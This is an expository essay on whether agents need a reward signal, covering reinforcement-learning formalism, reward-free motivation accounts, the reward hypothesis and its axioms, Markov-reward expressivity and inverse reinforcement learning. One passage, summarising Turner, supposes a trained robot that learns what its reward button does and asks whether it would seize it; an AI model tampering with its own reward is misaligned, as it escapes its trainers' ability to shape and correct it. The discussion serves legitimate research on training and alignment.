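# Do agents need a reward signal? Reward-free accounts of motivation and their rivals

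## What a reward signal is and what needing one could mean

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act well by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a single number, called the reward signal. Theorists describe the agent as trying to maximize the expected sum of these numbers over time. Psychologists and neuroscientists have adopted the same mathematics to model animals and people, and they use it as a theory of motivation. On this theory, a rat presses a lever because pressing has brought reward before.

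Several rival accounts do without a numerical reward signal. They propose that agents instead keep as much control over their future as they can (empowerment), act to make their expectations come true (the free-energy account), or keep many future paths open (maximum occupancy). Other theorists start from curiosity, or from the body's need to hold quantities such as temperature near a set point. Proponents often call such accounts "reward-free". Whether these accounts remove reward or rename it depends on what counts as a reward, and people have meant at least four different things by the claim that an agent needs one.

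### The formal background

At each step, the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) give the probability of each new state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can observe the state, this is a Markov decision process. It is the basic model in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook.

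For example, suppose an animal lives on a grid and can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is, which gives it nine actions. Every step uses one unit of energy, visiting a food source restores some, and the animal dies when its energy reaches zero. The state is the animal's cell together with its energy level. Death is an absorbing state, meaning one the animal cannot leave. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated such an animal in an arena of four rooms with food in a corner of each. In one version, a visit to the food restored 10 units of energy and the animal could store up to 100.

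That description does not include a reward. Reinforcement learning adds a reward function R(s,a), which assigns a number to each action in each state, and the designer has to choose it. The designer could give the animal a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead, or a reward of 1 for each meal. These two reward functions give the animal different tasks in the same grid.

The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

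G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a γ below 1 keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks. In Murphy's example of a short corridor with a reward at one end, an agent with γ = 0 is indifferent to a goal more than one step away, an agent with γ = 1 values a detour as much as the direct route, and an agent with γ = 0.9 prefers the shortest path.

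The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Take the animal that earns 1 per step alive, with γ = 0.9, three units of energy left and a policy that never leads it to food. It has three steps to live, so its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The Bellman equation gives the same result one step at a time:

V(s) = E[R(s,a) + γV(s′)]

where E is the average over the policy's actions and the states that follow. With two units left the animal's value is 1.9, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 is again 2.71. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over them:

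V\*(s) = maxₐ { R(s,a) + γE[V\*(s′)] }

If food lies two steps away, the animal can reach it in time and keep itself fed for ever. Its value then satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10, and taking the maximum selects the steps towards the food. An agent that knows the grid can find these values by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, a method called value iteration. Murphy also cites the result that every finite problem of this kind has at least one deterministic optimal policy. This matters for the rival accounts because, once an agent knows its world, reward alone gives it no reason to vary what it does.

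An agent that does not know the grid can learn from experience instead. After each step it corrects its estimate by a fraction η of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the quantity that many neuroscientists connect with dopamine.

The rival accounts need three further quantities, all from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is:

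H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

An animal in the open that chooses evenly among its nine actions has an action entropy of ln 9, about 2.2; one that always makes the same move has an entropy of zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

For the even chooser, the mutual information between its move and its next cell is also about 2.2 as long as every move takes it where it meant to go. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a noisy room in which the animal lands on a random neighbouring cell whatever it does, and there the mutual information is zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

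D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

It is zero only when the two are the same. An agent that always takes the same action scores 2.2 when measured against an even choice among nine actions, and an agent that chooses evenly among them scores zero.

### Four claims about needing a reward

Taken most literally, needing a reward signal means that the agent receives reward as an input. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, the learner observes the state of the environment and the reward at each moment. Murphy's formal definition also has the environment send the reward, but in his general picture of a small agent in a big world, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its own state with its goal. The two descriptions differ largely in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. The notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assign to the environment whatever the agent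 cannot change at will, which always includes the computation of reward because it defines the task. By that rule, the circuits that make a rat hungry are part of the rat's environment. This convention is harmless as a definition, but it obscures an empirical question about living creatures, which is whether any part of them produces a reward signal. The world gives a rat food rather than a number, so any reward signal the rat has must be produced inside it.

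A separate claim is that the agent computes with a reward function, which it can do without receiving any reward. A planner that has the map of the grid, the transition probabilities and the rule "1 per step alive" can run value iteration before the animal moves and then follow the result. Conversely, an agent using Q-learning, a common method, receives rewards but has no reward function. It keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state, and after every step it shifts one entry towards the reward it got plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because it stores only these running estimates of returns, it cannot work out what reward an untried cell would give.

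Another claim is that an observer can describe the agent as if it maximised reward. Anyone who watches the animal turn towards food as its energy runs low can write down a reward function that makes this the best thing to do. The description may predict the animal's behaviour well without implying anything about what goes on inside it. Murphy points out that infinitely many reward functions make any given expert's behaviour optimal, so such a description is easy to find.

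The last claim is that reward shaped the agent in the past, whatever the agent does now. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes being shaped by feedback from steering towards an outcome through action. When an agent's training has a cut-off, the agent still steers afterwards but is no longer shaped. In people, who never stop learning, both go on at once. The essay expresses caution about bringing evolution in here, since humans are born with very few target states (suckling is one) and learn the rest from feedback. That caution is justified, because natural selection can explain why a creature has a hunger system, but reproductive success is not a number that reaches the creature step by step. An evolutionary history of selection therefore does not show that the creature has ever had a reward signal in the technical sense.

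An agent trained purely by imitation shows that most of these claims are distinct. In behaviour cloning, as Murphy describes it, the learner sees no rewards. It sees only recordings of an expert, and training adjusts its policy to match the expert's actions in the states the expert visited, for instance by minimising the KL divergence between the two policies. Suppose the expert is an animal that forages well. The copy will go to food when its energy is low and will live a long time. It receives no reward, contains no reward function, and was not shaped by reward, though the expert may have been. An observer can still describe the copy as a reward maximiser.

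The copy is trained only on states that the expert visited. If the expert never let its energy fall to two units in the middle of a room, the copy has no example to follow there, and a small early mistake can lead it into such a state. A planner with a reward function could work out what to do. Some imitation methods therefore reintroduce reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices and then optimises it, so the resulting agent uses a reward function without ever receiving a reward signal.

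### Trained by reward without pursuing it

The harder case is an agent that was trained with reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that such an agent generally does not end up pursuing reward. He quotes Sutton and Barto's definition of reinforcement learning, learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", as an example of the mistake of assuming that it does. By his test, an agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward of eating pizza, with no pizza, over pizza that brings no reward. An agent could pass this test without explicitly representing reward.

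Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters directly, the reward comes after the action and determines how strongly the update makes that action more likely in similar situations. The network need never receive the reward as an input. Turner gives the example of a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led up to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby or deciding to take out a wallet. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was already having them and acting on them.

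Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot later learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, because training has strengthened its computations about trash, not about the button. A robot that cares about clearing trash would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make the robot care about pressing the button instead and stop clearing trash.

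Turner argues that an agent trained by selection for high reward need not want high reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue genetic fitness as such. Selection for reward is also selection for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours red-seekers as much as reward-seekers. Similarly, after training on a grid with food in the corners, the foraging animal may have learned to go to food or to go to corners, and only moving the food would show which.

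Another reply cites proofs that some learning methods converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner accepts this for value iteration, where a large reward anywhere raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach it. In his example, an agent that ran the method to the end would set out to fetch a drug on the far side of the world. But he denies that real learners meet the conditions of such theorems, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon be dead. He also exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world.

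Turner's forecast about what trained agents will come to care about remains a conjecture. The essay contains no experiments, and he offers his account of how values form as a tentative model. The evidence from humans is mixed. He grants that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and in a footnote he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, which he leaves open, that is close to the choice that distinguishes a reward optimizer.

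The grid example proves the narrower point without relying on the forecast. We can train the animal by Q-learning until it forages well, record the highest-valued action for each combination of cell and energy level, and then delete the values. If the animal follows the resulting list of actions, it behaves exactly as before but neither receives nor represents reward. This way of producing the list required reward, but the animal doesn't need reward once it has the list.

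### What "reward-free" means

Agents that theorists call reward-free usually do maximise something. "Reward-free" here means that they use no extrinsic reward, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define as any function R(s,a) that depends on neither the agent's policy nor the transition probabilities. Such a reward stays the same while the agent improves its policy or learns how the world works. An intrinsic reward is any reward signal that does depend on one of these and can therefore change as the agent learns. More broadly, an intrinsic objective is a quantity computed from the agent's own policy, its beliefs or its model of the world.

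The agent that they propose maximises the entropy of its future actions and states. In the version they use for most of their simulations, only the actions count, and the value function obeys

V(s) = H(A|s) + γE[V(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation with action entropy in place of reward, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call that term an intrinsic reward. The resemblance to ordinary reinforcement learning can be very close. Take again the animal with three units of energy and no food in reach, in open space with γ = 0.9. If it chooses evenly among its nine actions until it dies, its entropy return is 2.71 × ln 9, about 5.95, which is the return for staying alive multiplied by a constant. If it instead moves in a straight line for the same three steps, the return for staying alive is still 2.71, but the entropy return is zero. The two returns differ because the intrinsic reward depends on what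 else the animal might have done, whereas the extrinsic reward depends only on where it is and what it does there.

On this definition, a reward can be extrinsic even if it depends on something inside the animal's body. A reward for keeping energy near 50 units is extrinsic because energy is part of the state. A reward of 1 per step alive is also extrinsic, although survival seems like the least arbitrary aim a creature could have. The exploration bonus, a common device in machine learning, gives an agent more reward for actions it has seldom tried in a given state. This bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, so it is intrinsic even when engineers add it to an ordinary reward.

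Machine-learning researchers also use "reward-free" for training in which an agent first explores without reward, so that it can quickly find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function they supply later. By contrast, the animal that maximises its action entropy is not preparing for a later reward, and it keeps maximising that entropy even in a grid it already knows completely.

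## Which goals can be written as a reward

If a reward function can capture every goal, a reward-free account of motivation is at most a different notation for one that uses reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he proposed in 2004, is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) signal.

The best argument for the hypothesis comes from expected utility theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected utility. An animal that consistently trades off food, safety and rest therefore behaves as if it weighed them on a common scale. A designer who finds that scale can try to turn it into a reward.

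*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) defends a stronger thesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. This would explain why creatures have perception, memory and language, since an agent in a complex environment needs such abilities to get much reward. A squirrel that maximises its food has to tell good nuts from bad ones and remember where it hid them. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble would, on this account, push an agent to classify pebbles, understand tides and persuade people to help. The thesis is appealing because it explains many abilities with one simple objective instead of a separate objective for each.

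Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that maximising reward does not explain many of these activities, including perception, language and imitation. The objection has some force, because an ability can help an agent earn reward without having arisen from the pursuit of it. The animal that learned to forage by copying an expert gained the expert's skill without ever receiving a reward. Both theses also assume that a single number can express the goals in question, which mathematicians can check.

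### The axioms behind the hypothesis

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles over histories. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only limits the histories the agent can bring about. A policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if, from some step onwards, the gamble over histories that π₁ produces always ranks at least as high as the one π₂ produces.

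Completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, requires that for every pair of options, at least one is at least as good as the other. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that all goals meet this condition. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A defender can answer that the axiom allows indifference, and that an agent who has to choose will do one or the other. But being indifferent between two options is different from having no ranking of them. If someone is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, slightly better coffee should make them prefer the breakfast. Someone who cannot compare the two may still be undecided after the coffee improves. The defender's answer may be enough for predicting behaviour, but it does not establish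 that the person's goal included a ranking before they chose.

Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Suppose an animal compares feeding sites on food, safety and nearness, and always prefers the site that wins on two of the three. Site X has the most food, then Y, then Z. Site Y is the safest, then Z, then X. Site Z is the nearest, then X, then Y. The animal therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which violates transitivity. Bowling and colleagues argue that no coherent goal can involve such a cycle. Transitivity is the least controversial of the axioms, since without it the animal has no best site and would keep moving from one to the next.

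Independence requires that an agent's preference between A and B stay the same when it has an equal chance of getting either one and otherwise gets a third thing, C. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. Goals that put a limit on an average violate this axiom. Suppose an animal wants as many meals as possible while keeping its chance of death at or below 5%. Patch A offers one meal and no danger. Patch B offers three meals and a 10% chance of death, so the limit rules it out and the animal prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the animal goes out. A plan to visit A on heads brings half a meal on average, while a plan to visit B on heads brings 1.5 meals and a 5% chance of death. The limit allows both, so the animal now prefers the plan to visit B.

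Bowling and colleagues have a good reply to goals of this kind. Once the coin has landed heads, the animal again faces a plain choice between A and B. It prefers A, so it abandons its plan only because the coin can no longer land tails. Bowling and colleagues grant that one may reject independence, but they find it much harder to accept that the best way to continue depends on what could have happened but didn't.

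People also violate independence in the Allais paradox, which Abel and colleagues cite against the hypothesis. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice only removes an 89% chance of a million from both options, which under independence should not change the preference. Bowling and colleagues answer such findings by separating a person's goals from the behaviour used to pursue them, which may be irrational. This protects the hypothesis as an account of rational goals but makes it less useful as a theory of what motivates actual people and animals.

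Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. An animal that puts safety strictly before food violates it. Let A be two safe meals, B one safe meal and C death. Any gamble with a chance of death is worse than one safe meal, and two safe meals for certain are better, so no probability makes the animal indifferent. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses such strict priorities, known as lexicographic orderings, as an example of a goal that no single number can represent. A defender of scalar reward can point out that this animal would never leave its burrow to eat if leaving carried any danger. In a finite problem, a large enough weight on safety also selects the same best policy as a strict priority, although it ranks some of the other policies differently.

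Preferences that satisfy these four axioms have a utility function u over histories, and a reward follows from it at once. After each step t, pay the agent the change in utility that the step brought, given the history h so far:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. As Bowling and colleagues note, this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

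The usual reward in reinforcement learning is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. For such a reward to exist, preferences must also satisfy an axiom about time, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any futures A and B

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Placing an experience in front of two futures may weaken the preference between them but may not reverse it. A taste for variety violates this axiom. Someone who prefers a banana after an apple must, by the equation, value bananas above apples in general, and so can never prefer an apple after a banana.

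The theorem follows in a few lines. Let the empty history have utility 0, let r(t) be the utility of the single step t, and take B to be the empty history. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

and applying it repeatedly turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms. The discount may vary from step to step, so the theorem covers goals with a natural end, where γ drops to 0, as well as goals without one. A reward with one fixed discount factor can express fewer goals. Bowling and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. If goals are rankings of histories, then the hypothesis is true of exactly those goals that satisfy the five axioms.

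### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had studied the problem from a designer's side. Their designer, Alice, knows what she wants and has to write a reward function that leads a learner, Bob, to do it. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be better than every other policy;
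- a partial ordering of policies, for instance into great, good and bad ones;
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the subgoal within twenty".

For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward makes exactly these four the best.

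A smaller example shows why. Suppose the world alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever the agent does, and a coin toss decides where it starts. In each state the agent can choose L or R, and the task is to take the same action in both. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 10, or 5 for each state. Write LR for the policy that chooses L in X and R in Y. The four policies have these values:

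V(LL) = 5R(X,L) + 5R(Y,L)

V(RR) = 5R(X,R) + 5R(Y,R)

V(LR) = 5R(X,L) + 5R(Y,R)

V(RL) = 5R(X,R) + 5R(Y,L)

The values of LL and RR add up to five times the sum of all four rewards, and so do the values of LR and RL. No choice of rewards can therefore make LL and RR each strictly better than both LR and RL, because the first pair would then have a larger total than the second. A reward of 1 for L in both states, with nothing for R, gives LL a value of 10, LR and RL 5 each, and RR 0. Adding a reward of 1 for R in both states gives all four policies a value of 10.

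Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. They report that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help. This is because an agent can get from any suboptimal policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change an improvement. To get from RR to LL, it must pass through LR or RL. If LL is the best policy and RR is worse, then one of the mixed policies must be better than RR. If LL and RR are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the mixed policies are optimal too.

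Loosening a task can make it expressible as a reward. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except RR. If she requires the three acceptable policies to be equally good, no reward works, because by the sums above RR would be equally good too. If she only requires each of them to be better than RR, a reward of 1 for L is enough.

Inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. They checked each set with a linear program, which finds a suitable reward function in polynomial time if one exists and otherwise shows that there is none. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They expect such trends to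 depend on the environments they chose.

### What memory repairs and what it costs

The same-action task violates the axioms' condition on time, because the action the agent should prefer in one state depends on the action it took in the previous one. Including the agent's previous action in the state fixes this. State X then splits into "X after L" and "X after R", and Y splits the same way, with a blank memory at the first step. The designer can now give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always chooses L gets 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a value of 9, and the same is true of always choosing R. The two mixed policies switch actions at every step, so they have a value of 0.

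Researchers have turned this repair into a general method. A reward machine, for example, keeps a record of what has happened and bases each reward on that record and the latest step. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example, in a two-state environment, of a policy ranking that reward machines can induce but ordinary Markov rewards cannot. Bowling and colleagues also allow the designer's observations to include such a machine, so preferences need to satisfy the condition on time only for the enlarged state.

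Remembering one action takes little memory, and animals do have memories, but this repair changes the hypothesis. Originally, it was that any goal in a given world can be expressed by some reward. The amended version is only that any goal can be expressed by a reward under some description of the world, and the designer may have to know the goal before choosing the description. The memory required can also become very large. To express "never enter the same cell twice" on a grid of 100 cells, the state has to record which cells the agent has already visited, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn from rewards that depend on its whole history.

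With unlimited memory, every history is its own state, and the hypothesis becomes the trivial version in which the reward is the change in utility. Reward then adds nothing to utility theory, because the designer must already know the utility of every history to write the reward down. The hypothesis is informative only to the extent that creatures' goals need little memory, which is an empirical question that the theorems do not settle. Memory also does not help with the other axioms. Incomparable goods stay incomparable, and an agent whose goal puts a limit on an average will still abandon its plans.

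### Several objectives

Animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that the reward should be a vector with a separate component for each objective, rather than a single number. Silver and colleagues had held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights cannot select every reasonable compromise. Suppose one place offers 10 units of food and no water, another offers 10 of water and no food, and a third offers 4 of each. With a weight of w on food and 1 − w on water, the places score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two always scores 5 or more, so no weighting selects the third.

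Whether this counts against scalar reward depends on what the animal needs. If it only needs a good average of each, it can choose between the lopsided places by coin toss and get 5 of each on average, which is better than 4 of each. If it needs both food and water within one life, it will die in either lopsided place. Its utility is something like the smaller of its two totals. That utility assigns a number to each history, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and an animal that remembers both totals can receive a Markov reward for each rise in the smaller one.

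Ranking policies by the smaller of the two averages cannot be written as a reward, even with memory. Each lopsided place scores 0, while a coin toss between them scores 5, which violates independence. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of those rewards does. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes ranking by the worst average, by strict priorities or by the number of targets a policy meets.

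Several rewards together can express more than one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises that set. Two rewards are enough for the same-action task. The first gives 1 for L in X and −1 for L in Y, and the second gives the opposite. LL and RR score 0 on both, while LR and RL each score 5 on one and −5 on the other, so the acceptable policies are exactly those that score at least 0 on both. But the agent then has to satisfy two conditions rather than maximise a single sum.

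Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that natural selection has a single objective, reproductive fitness, but produces creatures with many, and that no chemical or region in the brain acts as a universal reward signal. A part of the prefrontal cortex may represent different goods on a common scale, but their relative values change, with food worth more to a hungry animal and drink to a thirsty one. This change is weaker evidence than they suggest, because hunger is part of the animal's state, and an ordinary reward function R(s,a) can give more reward for food when energy is low. The change therefore rules out a fixed reward for each meal, but not a scalar reward.

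Their argument from learning is more persuasive. An agent that has learned only the total value of a spring with fruit trees beside it does not know how much of that value came from water. If its needs change in a way its training did not cover, it has to learn again. An agent that keeps separate estimates for food and water can recombine them immediately. Silver and colleagues could answer that an agent with a single reward might develop such separate signals. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable but say that building the signals in is more practical. That is a reason for engineers to prefer vectors, and perhaps for evolution to have produced them, but it does not show that a scalar is insufficient in principle.

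### Risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot in general represent risk-averse utilities, which Silver and colleagues also listed among the things a scalar reward can represent. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the logarithm of another's, or to any of the other curved functions that economists use to model risk aversion.

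The reason is that a cautious agent's choice can depend on what it already has. Suppose an agent values its total winnings by their square root and can take either 5 for certain or an even chance of 11 or nothing. Starting from zero, it takes the 5, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. If it already has 100, it gambles, because the certain option is worth √105, about 10.25, and the gamble is worth about 10.27. A reward that ignores past winnings cannot produce both choices. An agent that remembers its total can receive the increase in the square root as its reward, so this goal, too, needs only memory to be written as a reward. Skalse and Abate add that in a particular environment, where many trajectories never occur, a suitable Markov reward sometimes exists even without memory. But the designer would have to know the environment in detail to find that reward, and it would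 not carry over to another environment.

Memory does not help with the goals that Skalse and Abate call modal, which concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Suppose the agent jumps down from a ledge. The jump breaks the instruction only if there is no ramp back up, but the history up to that moment is the same either way. For any single world, a designer can work out which states have a way back and write an ordinary reward that penalises the others. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward does this in every world, unless the goal doesn't actually depend on the world's transition probabilities.

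Modal goals therefore violate an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make before stating any axiom, namely that a goal is a ranking of histories. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues note that preferences are only one language for describing goals and recommend considering others, such as logical formulas. A defender of reward can respond by adding a map of the world to the agent's state, so that the reward can depend on whether there is a way back. But such a reward changes with the transition probabilities, which makes it intrinsic, like a reward that depends on the agent's own policy. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent could influence what it later observes, is also modal, since locking a door can lower it even if the agent was never going to open that door.

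## Why a reward can be fitted to almost any behaviour

The expressivity theorems are about whether a reward can capture a given goal. An observer of an animal instead has to infer a reward from behaviour, which is difficult because too many rewards fit.

A reward of zero for every action in every state gives every policy a value of zero. Every policy is then optimal, including whichever one the animal follows. An observer who wants to single out the animal's own policy can pay the animal for doing what it does. If π(s) is the action the animal takes in state s, let

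Rπ(s,a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Suppose an animal earns a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that policy π prescribes, and 0 for any other action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always following π has a value of 10. Any other action earns 0 at once and at most 9 in discounted later reward, so π is the only optimal policy.

The construction works for absurd behaviour too. Suppose an animal has three units of energy and food two steps away, but walks in a small circle until it starves. Rπ makes this optimal, but only if the reward continues after death, when the animal's only action is to stay dead. If the reward stopped at death, the circling animal would earn 2.71, while an animal that spent two steps reaching 10 units of food and then followed the circling policy for its remaining eleven steps would earn about 5.56.

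### Working backwards from behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, made this backward inference a research problem. They wanted to help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists find out what reward a natural system optimises. They first characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which are those that make the policy's action in every state worth at least as much as each alternative. For a fixed policy in a known world, the value of each action is a weighted sum of the rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. In a world with one state and two actions, L and R, if an animal always chooses L, we can infer only that r(L) ≥ r(R), which is true of half of all possible pairs of numbers.

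Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This convention excludes the zero reward but provides no further evidence about the animal. Rπ does rather well by this standard, since every departure from the policy loses at least 1 unit of reward.

An observer can learn more about an agent's reward when the agent sometimes chooses the worse action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, but they resolve the problem for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. With one state and a bonus equal to the action entropy, such an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to that action's reward. If it chooses L 73% of the time and R 27%,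 then r(L) − r(R) = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The observer learns this difference but cannot detect a constant added to both rewards.

The observer can make this inference only by knowing that the agent plans in this way. Without that knowledge, the entropy bonus makes the triviality problem worse by extending it to stochastic policies. Suppose an animal follows the policy π₀, and the observer proposes the reward ln π₀(a|s). For any policy, expected reward plus action entropy then equals the negative of that policy's KL divergence from π₀. This sum reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy is exactly π₀. An account that combines entropy with a freely chosen reward can therefore fit any policy, so the triviality problem is not unique to reward.

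### Why simplicity does not settle it

A reward of 1 per meal is much simpler than Rπ, so it seems that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, could decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it cannot when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function together with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Any reward at all is compatible with the observed policy, since some planner turns it into that policy. Three absurd pairs always fit:

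- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward;
- Rπ, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- minus Rπ, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few extra lines added to the program for any pair that fits will apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs, so the programs for those pairs are at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also adds little length, so simplicity is no basis for distinguishing a person's reward from its opposite. All this assumes a programming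 language in which these operations are short.

They also argue, without a proof, that a person's true planner and reward take considerably longer to describe than the absurd pairs. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of the policy includes only what people would pay, while a description of the true planner and reward must also specify how much of each price was a mistake.

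Their result is a serious problem for serving a person's preferences, but it matters less for explaining behaviour. Maximising R and minimising −R are the same computation. For an animal that forages almost perfectly, the shortest program for its policy would probably contain a map, a search procedure and a rule about staying alive. The absurd pairs are then short only because their programs contain the same rule. Simplicity can therefore be evidence that something like a reward organises the behaviour, even though it can't show that the animal wants this reward.

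### What makes a reward explanatory

The same triviality arises in debates about whether rational agents must be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes goal-directedness to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She is answering Rohin Shah, who had argued that maximising a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this logic, but replies that a system will seem goal-directed if it is useful to model it as a maximiser. Shah has objected that anyone who expects an agent's goals to be simple already assumes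 that it is goal-directed. This is hardly a problem in the study of animals, since observers can find out whether a simple goal fits an animal's behaviour.

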